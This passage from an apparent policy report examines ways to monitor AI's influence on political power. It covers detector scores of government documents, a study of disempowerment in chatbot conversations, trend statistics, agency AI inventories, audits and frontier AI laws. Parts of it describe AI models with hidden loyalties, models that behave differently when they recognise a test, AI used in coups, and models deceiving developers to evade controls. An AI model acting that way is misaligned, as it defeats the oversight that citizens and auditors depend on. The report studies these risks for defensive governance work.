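Only the first four sources show a statistically significant signal in 2026. More than half of DARPA's average comes from one competition announcement, which scored 0.66. The White House office's score of zero is based on five documents.

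Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that AI writing in the United States is concentrated in publications that come after policy decisions, while in China it appears closer to policymaking, since the Cyberspace Administration writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. The claim about China is weaker than it sounds because their collection from the Cyberspace Administration mixes rules with news and commentary. One document that scored 1.00 for AI writing is an essay explaining a new policy on digital services for foreign visitors. The State Council's formal acts show almost no AI writing.

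The method has other limits. Detectors can miss paraphrased AI text and misclassify unfamiliar kinds of text, and there is little independent evidence of Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. The Cyberspace Administration scored 0.01 even in 2021, probably because of detector error, so its score of 0.02 in 2024 may not indicate any AI use. Pangram also helped fund the study. But the method is cheap and anyone can repeat it without the government's cooperation, which makes it a useful check on official inventories of AI use.

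Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show who made a decision. One minister might decide to ban a pesticide after months of argument and then have AI write the announcement, which would score close to 1. Another might ask AI whether to ban it, accept the answer and type the announcement herself, which would score 0. Authorship is a particularly poor guide to who makes the army's decisions in the case of *Military Review*, because its essays come largely from individual officers and researchers and do not necessarily represent the army's views.

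Drafting can still carry some power. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that control can move to whoever decides what gets reported, which information reaches ministers and how a first draft is worded, while formal authority stays where it was. A rising score is therefore a reason to find out how an office works. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose scoring a fixed set of sources each month and using the results to choose where to conduct interviews or search purchasing records.

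### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

AI could also affect politics through the beliefs and choices of ordinary citizens. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper lists Anthropic as the affiliation of two of its four researchers, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

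"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one of its examples, someone who wants to protect a forest asks AI to draft her comment on a development plan. If the comment misstates her position, her action does not express her values, even though she understands the situation correctly.

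A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. AI models screened the conversations and rated the relevant ones from none to severe on each of the three dimensions. A conversation had severe potential to distort a person's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. On a test set that people also rated, more than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

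Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development.

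The study also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people may never realise what happened or may not return to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm rose that summer and fell again by the end of the period. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, since the rate also increased within the riskiest subjects. But people who leave ratings are not typical users,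 and the mix of people leaving them may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes would have made up less of the sample.

People gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. This is a problem for another idea in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, asking people whether they feel disempowered, because some of those most affected may be quite satisfied.

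The study by Sharma and colleagues offers little evidence about entrenchment, partly because it defines empowerment by outcomes in a given situation, not by capacities. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense. A citizen would count as empowered if she understood that her government was impossible to remove, disliked it, and acted on her values as far as she could. A monitor concerned with lasting political power would need to measure her lost capacity to remove the government.

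### Dashboards and other lists of indicators

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* displays metrics of AI's influence across economic, cultural and social systems alongside recent news. It is meant to show whether AI is becoming indispensable while human participation declines. Collecting these figures makes them easier to follow, but many readily available statistics about AI measure only adoption. If programmers let AI write all their code, the adoption figure would be the same whether they were losing control or getting far more done.

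Kulveit and colleagues call for more direct measures of human influence. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common close relationships with AI are. Their political measures include AI's role in courts and policymaking, whether democratic processes still change outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

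The last of these bears most directly on entrenchment and is also the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor would lack external reference points, and leave open where the tipping points are and how changes in the economy, culture and the state would affect one another.

These measures will miss some of what matters. One of Kulveit's co-authors keeps a log of warning signs and hopeful developments, the *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, which has covered Albania's AI minister. A log can include events that nobody thought to count in advance, but it is harder to compare over time because its author may notice more in months when AI is in the news.

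### False alarms over fifty years

A monitor that runs for decades will raise false alarms even if its methods are sound. Suppose it tests an indicator once a year and each test has a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the average number is 2.5. A dashboard with 20 such indicators would average one false alarm a year.

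The monitor could demand stronger evidence before raising the alarm, but it would then take longer to notice a real change. Suppose that the share of planning decisions that a town's staff accept without changes rises by 0.5 percentage points a year, and that random variation has a standard deviation of 3 points. After *n* annual readings, the uncertainty in the estimated trend, known as its standard error, is

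3 ÷ √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12)

With 12 readings, the standard error of the estimated trend is 0.25 points a year. The true trend of 0.5 points a year is about twice that, which is roughly the threshold for detecting a trend with the usual 5% test. Chance variation puts the estimate above or below this threshold about equally often, so the monitor has about a 50% chance of detecting the trend. It needs about 15 readings for an 80% chance. If it must also estimate the size of the random variation from the same data, it needs 13 readings for a 50% chance.

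Early results could easily be falsely reassuring. If the true trend is rising, there is still a 30% chance that the trend fitted to the first five readings points downwards. The Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* gives a real example from the global temperature record, which shows undeniable warming since 1850 but includes stretches of 10 to 15 years when temperatures fell.

The calculation also assumes that one year's random variation is unrelated to the next year's. Political data often break this assumption, since a scandal or a change of government can affect several years in a row. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) showed for environmental data that the number of years needed to detect a trend increases strongly with the size and persistence of the random variation. Detecting a trend of 5% per decade typically took from about 10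 years to more than 20.

### AI changes faster than annual statistics can follow

A monitor that took annual readings from 2021, the baseline year of the document study, would take its twelfth in 2032. *PLA Daily*'s score went from 0.01 to 0.16 in a single year. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that rate, a share of 10% would reach 100% in less than five years, so growth would have to slow well before the monitor had its 12 readings.

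Fast changes like these are easy to detect. A slow loss of influence takes longest to confirm, and by the time the evidence is clear, the office may have renewed its contract several times and lost the staff who remembered the old procedure. Measuring every three months would shorten the wait. If the random variation in each quarterly reading were just as large and still independent, the monitor would have an even chance of detecting the loss after about seven and a half years. Variation that lasted several quarters would reduce that gain, because four readings affected by the same scandal provide little more information than one.

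### Changing definitions and missing baselines

Over decades, a monitor will have to change some of its questions. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that this change raised the measured adoption rate from about 10% to 17%, with no matching surge in actual use. In the planning example, a real trend would take 14 years to produce the same 7-point rise.

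The new question was better because many firms use AI for marketing or accounting. The monitor should still ask both the old and new versions for a few years and publish both results, so that later researchers can join the two series. When a company updates its detection software, the monitor should also run the new version on old documents, including those from the baseline year.

Measuring AI's political influence over decades is possible only if someone has kept the records. The Chinese science ministry's website has material only from late 2023 onward, so Atkinson and O'Bryan had to get older briefings from the Internet Archive. They could not recover one ethics announcement from 2025 because the ministry had removed the page and both attached files. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to measure their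 trend.

Nobody can go back and record how long planning officers spent on each case before they had AI. Some offices have hardly automated yet, so the next few years may be the last chance to measure staff skills, decision times and the cost of working without AI. These baselines would be worth collecting even before researchers decide how to use them.

### Gaming the indicators

People who know how a monitor will judge them can improve their scores without changing the behavior it is meant to measure. A ministry could paraphrase AI-written documents to avoid detection. If auditors treated rarely overriding AI recommendations as a warning sign, officials could reject a few harmless ones each month. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, but an agency could meet such a rule by appointing committee members who always vote with the software.

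Planted cases are harder to game if officials do not know which ones they are, since the only reliable way to do well is to read everything carefully. The monitor could also combine indicators that are difficult to satisfy together. An official who rejects recommendations at random will raise the override rate but will also reject many good ones, which a review of a sample would reveal. Because the public cannot check a secret test, the monitor could publish each year's planted cases after it has finished with them.

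### Choosing thresholds for action

The usual 5% level is a convention, and a monitor can choose another. For the planning example, the choices look like this:

| Chance of a false alarm per test | Average false alarms in 50 yearly tests | Annual readings for at least even odds of detecting the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 17 |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten unnecessary two-week inspections in 50 years are worth accepting to find out three years earlier, but 2.5 mistaken shutdowns of a benefits system would be far too many. A monitor could therefore use a loose threshold for looking more closely and a strict one for anything that would disrupt services or cancel contracts.

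Climate change planners have faced this problem for years. They write policies that track outside developments, called signposts, and change course when those developments reach triggers set in advance. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* describes the balance between the unnecessary costs of acting too early and the avoidable damage of acting too late. Setting the trigger in advance is particularly useful in politics because a government that dislikes a result will be tempted to argue that the threshold was too low.

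*How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* proposes judging a set of signposts by relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. For AI, the first two often conflict. The ability to remove an AI supplier is highly relevant to political power but hard to observe unless someone tries to remove one. AI-written text is easy to observe but only loosely relevant. Parsimony matters because each extra indicator adds false alarms.

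AI's political influence is harder to monitor than sea level, which flood planners can measure directly and which does not respond to their thresholds. A political monitor can get closer to direct measurement by testing what institutions can still do without AI instead of waiting for trends. Once a year, for example, a town could process a week of planning applications without AI and compare the results with a standard set beforehand, such as finishing within a month. One failed test would be better evidence of whether the town could go back to working without AI than several years of usage figures. But the failure might have an innocent explanation, such as an unusually busy week, so the town should repeat the test before spending much money in response.

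Someone also has to be responsible for interpreting the results. In the Netherlands, PBL's *Keeping track of adaptation in the Dutch delta* (2016) recommended that the national programme for flood protection and fresh water create a group to review external signals regularly and work out what they meant for its plans. An equivalent group for AI would need access to records of overrides, staffing figures and supplier contracts, most of which agencies and companies now keep private.

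## Disclosure, audits and outside oversight of AI in politics

American federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The inventories list where agencies use AI, but contain very little about how much it influences decisions or whether an agency could still function without it.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, 105% more than in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) covers 41 agencies and reports growth of 69%. These growth rates imply 2024 totals of 1,757 and about 2,130, respectively. The difference may be because some agencies filed late. The measured growth therefore depends on which 2024 list a researcher uses.

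### What the inventories leave out

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, decides what agencies must report about their use of AI. For most uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report what the system is for, what it produces and which company supplied it. If a use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an important decision, the agency must also say whether it has tested the system and whether people can appeal. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories.

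A researcher can learn something about suppliers from these lists, such as that Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 uses. But most entries have no details about how the agency developed or bought the system. Brookings found that, where agencies did give details, contractors had worked on 72% of the systems in full operation. The form has no field for how often officials reject the AI's recommendations, how many staff could do the work by hand, or what it would cost to change supplier.

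OMB also lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI collectively, no matter how many offices have them. These include drafting briefings, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and choosing news articles. Software that does these tasks could come to control what a senior official reads, though an agency might reasonably regard them as clerical.

The definition of "high-impact" leaves another gap. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the most serious category, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. An office could give the same reason even if its staff approved almost every recommendation the AI made. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked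 some of the required information about managing risks.

Congress requires federal agencies to file inventories of the AI systems they use, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can press them for missing answers. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to file, and other agencies leave out national security systems. Agencies have to list a retired system only once, so anyone studying changes over decades would need to keep copies of past inventories. An inventory also cannot stop anyone from using AI, and OMB would be a poor check on a president who wanted AI systems loyal to the White House.

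### Auditors who answer to Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and can find what they failed to report. It published three reports in 2026 under the main title *Artificial Intelligence*. In March, GAO reported that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research projects. GAO also found that the agency's list of AI uses was incomplete, and that staff cuts had left the agency with too few skilled employees to support its AI tools.

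The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, although the government had been developing the requirement since 2020. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that because of staff turnover and missing records, they could not determine why it had not published one earlier. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories for 2022, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15.

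The third report, in October, covered the Defense Department. GAO learned that the department had recorded 378 uses of AI by February 2026, a figure missing from the public inventories. By then, the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). A staff shortage like this is an early warning that would not appear in an inventory, because an agency can list all its systems without employing anyone able to check them.

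GAO can recommend changes but not order them. In the October report, it asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI. GAO's findings have force only if Congress acts on them by passing laws, holding hearings or cutting budgets. GAO also audits after the fact, usually one agency or subject at a time. Its audits might reveal that an army is becoming dependent on one company, but they are unlikely to uncover a plot.

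### A court record for AI-assisted decisions

American courts usually review an agency's decision by reading the administrative record, the file of evidence, alternatives and reasons behind it. If AI helped make the decision, the record may contain a plausible explanation that had little to do with the result. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record whenever an agency relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide individual cases.

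The dossier would describe the system's data, tests, known failures and changes, and name the officials responsible for it. It would also state whether a human reviews each output and whether reviewers use their discretion. For a system from an outside supplier, the agency would have to disclose its rights to audit the system and move its data elsewhere. These disclosures would fill several gaps in the inventories. Caputo would require less detail for low-stakes systems, such as software that sorts mail.

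Caputo also proposes a "material-model-change trigger". An agency that made a material change to its software would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the effect. If the change in effect amended a rule, the agency would have to follow the usual legal process for amending one. At present, an agency can update its software without changing any written rule, even if the update denies benefits to more people, much as a stricter rule would. For example, if an agency decides a million benefit claims a year and an update raises the share it rejects from 30% to 33%, it would reject 30,000 more claims a year.

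Agencies would need to set the threshold carefully. If only changes of three percentage points or more counted, five updates that each raised the rejection rate by two points could together deny benefits to 100,000 more people a year without any single update reaching the threshold. An agency could detect the total increase by comparing each version with a fixed early version as well as the previous one.

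Under the third part of the proposal, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had met a defined audit standard and an independent reviewer had confirmed this. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the auditors missed. The court could then cancel the decisions, send them back to the agency or order a particular fix. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision by a flawed system could leave millions of people waiting for their benefits.

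It is less certain who would do the audits. Caputo suggests internal agency units, GAO, inspectors general and, for the most important systems, a central reviewer that might sit within OMB. But in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An auditor in the executive branch may therefore depend on the president, whose AI it is supposed to check. GAO is better placed because it works for Congress, though it would need more technical staff.

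The cost of audits is also uncertain. Caputo hopes that AI will make them much cheaper, since one AI system could check every decision another makes, while human reviewers can check only a sample. He accepts that his proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the systems. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) object to using more algorithms to control algorithms, because each layer leaves less room for human judgment. They want humans to lead the audits. One way to reconcile the two positions is to have AI check every decision and humans examine a random sample, including some decisions that the AI had approved.

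Even a good audit regime of this kind would miss much of the coup risk. The main statute on judicial review does not cover the president's own decisions or military authority exercised in the field in wartime. Audits would also do little about a minister who privately asks a chatbot which policies to consider, because that conversation might never enter a record.

### Measures aimed at developers

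An agency can document only what it knows about the model it bought. Forethought's report on coups therefore recommends that developers disclose more about their models and that governments reduce their reliance on any one developer.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Who could require it | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published behaviour rules | How a developer intends its models to respond to an illegal order | Legislators, or governments as customers | Models openly built to obey one person |
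| Audits for secret loyalty | Signs of a hidden allegiance in a model or its training | Legislators, or governments as customers | The release or purchase of a suspect model |
| Shared access to capabilities | What the most advanced models can do | Legislators, or governments as customers | One group's monopoly on those abilities |
| Purchase from several suppliers | Faults or slants that show up when rival systems disagree | The purchasing agency, or legislators | Dependence on one company |
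| Technical staff for legislatures | Errors in what agencies and companies report | The legislature itself | Nothing directly, but better laws and budgets can follow |

Behaviour rules, which companies often call model specs, are public documents that describe how a model should act. Forethought wants them to require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. It also wants AI systems that do research to refuse to bypass security or give new models secret loyalties. Publishing the rules gives outsiders a standard to test models against, and Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make each model break the rules.

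A company's public rules may not apply to the version of a model it sells to a military. GAO's October report describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. A developer could at least disclose that some customers' models have different rules, even if it had to keep the details secret.

Audits for secret loyalty would look for dispositions that no published document mentions. Forethought recommends examining the model, its training data and the code that trained it. For example, an auditor might give a model the same improper order twice, once as the company's chief executive and once as a stranger, and compare its responses. The auditor could then search the training data for examples that rewarded favouritism and confirm that the code and data produced the model the company sells.

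Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Auditors may also have much weaker technology than the company they are checking. Forethought thinks this gap could make a secret loyalty in a model very difficult to detect. If the company's own AI systems wrote the training code, the auditors would have to examine those systems too. The company's security controls would also have to restrict its senior executives, or one of them could replace the model after it passed the audit.

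Shared access would let several independent groups, including opposition parties, use a developer's most advanced models. But some of the abilities most useful in a coup, such as breaking into computer systems, are dangerous no matter who has them. Sharing them widely to reduce the risk of a monopoly therefore makes ordinary misuse more likely. The developer could limit misuse by giving outsiders only supervised access, but the supervisors would then see what opposition parties asked the models.

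### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several companies. How much this would help depends on how many compromised systems a coup would need. Suppose, for illustration, that each company's military AI has a 5% chance of having a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole automated force is compromised. With three suppliers whose risks are independent, the chance that all three are compromised falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14%.

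The second figure matters more if a third of the force is enough for a coup, and Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough if the rest stand aside. Using several suppliers would therefore help most if the other suppliers' systems were ready to resist an illegal seizure of power. Three suppliers would add little protection if they all built on the same underlying model. Forethought also proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

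For a civilian agency, the main benefit is being able to leave a vendor, which requires the right contract from the start. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials said they had difficulty finding technical experts to evaluate bids and understanding costs. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that GAO examined 13 purchases at four agencies, and that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them. Officials working on Maven, the military intelligence platform that Claude was connected to, struggled to determine which data and intellectual property rights would keep future competition possible. The federal emergency agency could not share some results from a mapping model with state governments because it had not obtained the rights when it signed the contract.

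Keeping a second supplier costs money every year, and the benefit may be invisible until the first fails or makes an unacceptable demand. A finance ministry looking for savings would be tempted to cancel the second contract. Legislators could make that harder by requiring agencies to publish when each contract ends and how long switching suppliers would take.

### Technical staff for legislatures

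Forethought also wants governments to build technical expertise in legislatures as well as in the executive. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Caputo argues that congressional staffs are now too small to match the specialists in agencies, which also control most of the records Congress relies on.

Caputo suggests that GAO or another congressional support agency could build AI tools for questioning those records. For instance, a legislator's assistant could ask which assumptions a cost estimate depends on and how the result changes under different assumptions. The tools would help a legislature that wanted to supervise the executive, but Caputo acknowledges that they cannot force oversight on legislators who would rather avoid its political consequences.

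A legislature that relied on the same AI company as the agencies could miss the same problems they do. It would need some staff who could check an agency's claims without that company's help. Hiring them may be difficult, since governments usually pay less than AI companies. An April 2026 Brookings report found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time posts explicitly requiring AI expertise.

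### What the frontier AI laws require

Several new laws apply to frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. California passed the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain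 whistleblowers, who may be outsiders' most likely source of information about a plot within a company.

The definition of catastrophic risk does not cover political influence in itself. It requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An AI system that helped steal an election would fall outside the definition if the theft did not cause deaths, injuries or damage on that scale.

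The law might also miss a secret loyalty. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A chief executive who had ordered the hidden loyalty could argue that the model had not deceived its developer. The law excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, an exemption legislators added by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the enacted rules for developers do not require them.

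SB 53 exempts companies' mandatory incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. California's technology department must review each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but it is not required to reconsider which risks count as catastrophic.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York and California define catastrophic risk in the same way. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. BillTrack50 lists penalties of up to $1 million for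 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version of the bill in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires that office's annual report, from 2028, to include recommended updates to the law and any developments relevant to the law's purposes. The office could use the report to propose that the law also cover political risks, although it doesn't have to.

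Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another Morrison Foerster article, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. These audits should make it harder for a company to publish a plan and ignore it. But the law is otherwise similar to California's and New York's, so the auditors will probably check plans for preventing physical and financial disasters.

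The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote, or if public authorities use them to decide who receives benefits. Suppliers of these systems must keep records, manage risks and make human oversight possible. The Act exempts tools that only help a campaign organise itself, because voters never see what they produce. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

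Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help them comply, and it lists harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers as one of these risks. The Commission can demand information, fine developers and ask them to withdraw a model. But the Act covers only some of the ways AI could influence voters and very little of how AI could entrench power. It excludes military and national security uses, and it does not require anyone to assess whether governments can still do without their AI suppliers.

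### Lobbying, donations and AI in campaigns

Older transparency laws on political influence deal mainly with people and money. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists' employers to file quarterly reports listing their clients, their spending, the subjects they lobbied on, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or say exactly what they asked for. Officials in Congress can refer those who fail to comply to federal prosecutors.

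The US Lobbying Disclosure Act excludes employees who spend less than 20% of their time lobbying for a client, so a chief executive who calls the president twice before an important decision may never count as a lobbyist. The Act's definition of a lobbyist also covers only individuals, so a company that replaced its lobbyists with AI agents that wrote to every member of Congress might have nobody to register. The EU does better on meetings, because commissioners and many senior officials publish whom they have met. Neither system covers a supplier that gains influence because an agency cannot function without it.

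Donor disclosure allowed journalists to trace the money behind the AI industry's super PACs in 2026. Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but non-profit groups generally do not have to. When a non-profit gives to a super PAC, the filing may therefore name only the non-profit. Donors who give to a super PAC in the last weeks of a campaign can also remain unnamed until after the vote. The commission can fine committees that break the rules, but only if four of its six members agree, and it lost its quorum in 2025 because of vacancies.

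Labels on AI material show voters that a machine made what they are looking at. The EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and requires anyone who publishes a realistic fake to disclose that it is fake. In the United States, the Federal Election Commission decided in 2024 not to write new rules for AI in campaign advertisements. More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI in elections, mostly concerning fake images, audio or video. Some have faced constitutional challenges on free speech grounds, and a federal judge struck down two of California's laws in 2025.

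A label can help a voter recognise a fake recording of a candidate. It is less useful in a conversation, because the voter may know that she is talking to a chatbot and still not know who instructed it. She may have started the conversation herself with an ordinary assistant, which no campaign has to label as advertising. Election authorities could learn more by requiring campaigns to file the instructions they give their AI systems, but these filings would not reveal any slant that the company supplying the model had built into it.

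### International bodies

Governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after their release, and its researchers worked on the experiments in which AI out-persuaded expert debaters. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. Tests by such institutes can show that a model is persuasive or deceptive, but not whether a ministry could stop using it.

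The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Around 30 countries have nominated experts to advise on it. The report covers manipulation and threats to human autonomy but does not recommend specific policies. Governments can use it to learn what researchers know, but it is of limited help on entrenchment because researchers have measured so little of it.

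The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to publish a yearly assessment. The panel includes experts from countries without advanced AI companies, which makes it a good place to discuss dependence on foreign suppliers. But its mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot properly examine automated armies. It also has no power to inspect companies or make governments hand over records.

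In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). That oversight could eventually cover AI's effects on political power, but governments would first have to agree on what the overseers may inspect, and for many of them that would mean accepting scrutiny of their own armies and police.

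Earlier that month, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and a shared system of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts might spread news of a hidden loyalty quickly if a signatory found one and chose to treat it as a serious incident.

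### Nobody tracks political entrenchment

No public body appears to be specifically responsible for tracking whether AI is making political power harder to remove. GAO audits agencies, the AI institutes test models, and election regulators follow donations, but nobody is required to combine their findings. As a result, a company could be the largest donor in one filing, the main supplier in an inventory and the developer of the model officials use for briefings, without any single regulator seeing all three.

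Organisations outside government do not fill this gap either. V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden, scores democracy in almost every country each year. A January 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment cites V-Dem's finding that the level of democracy experienced by the average person in 2024 had fallen to its 1985 level. But a falling score does not show whether AI contributed, and a country could keep a good score while its government lost the ability to change AI suppliers. The Carnegie paper describes current work on AI and democracy as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

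The proposal closest to this report's subject is *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025). It calls for continuously tracking indicators of democratic health, such as the integrity of elections and the quality of public debate, and publishing the results on dashboards and in annual reports. Independent bodies established by law would audit the system to prevent capture. The paper's list of risks includes concentrated power and governments' dependence on private AI companies.

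But it does not specifically measure entrenchment. Elections could be clean and public debate healthy while an agency lost its last employees who knew how to work without AI. An auditor would also have to test how long a switch would take and whether a new government could carry it out. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would build their system in stages over six years, starting with city pilots, and they acknowledge that powerful companies and governments may resist it. They do not propose a secure budget for the auditors or explain how the auditors would survive a hostile government. Some countries have tried to solve similar problems with public bodies for future generations, though none of these bodies was set up specifically to track AI's hold on political power.

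## Long-term public bodies, sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Elected governments tend to spend too little on protection against slow risks, because they pay for it now and somebody else is usually in office when it is needed. Suppose an agency can keep a manual alternative to its AI system for $2 million a year. The supplier has a 3% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost $200 million without the alternative. The alternative saves an expected $6 million a year, three times its cost. But a minister who cancels it at the start of a four-year term can show voters $8 million in savings by the end, and has an 89% chance of leaving office before the supplier fails.

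The philosophers John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, divide the causes of short-sighted political decisions into knowledge, motivation and institutions. Politicians know much less about the future than about the recent past, and they react more strongly to vivid dangers than to gradual trends. Like everyone else, they care most about people alive now. Elections reward benefits that voters can see within two to five years, and official budget forecasts rarely extend beyond a decade. Governments also can't guarantee that their promises will be kept, so taxpayers have good reason to resist paying for a programme that the next government may cancel.

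Some of this caution about the future is rational, and better information would reduce it. But information would not help in the minister's case, because she could know all the odds and still gain by cancelling the alternative.

### Four proposed institutions

John and MacAskill's most modest proposal is for research institutes inside government that would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policy. Their main precedent is Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in 1972 and produced about 750 studies. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff rated its reports useful or very useful, but Congress later closed it anyway. John and MacAskill want new institutes to choose their own subjects, and suggest that professional associations, not politicians, could pick the researchers. They also suggest that the legislature could be required to read and answer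 the reports.

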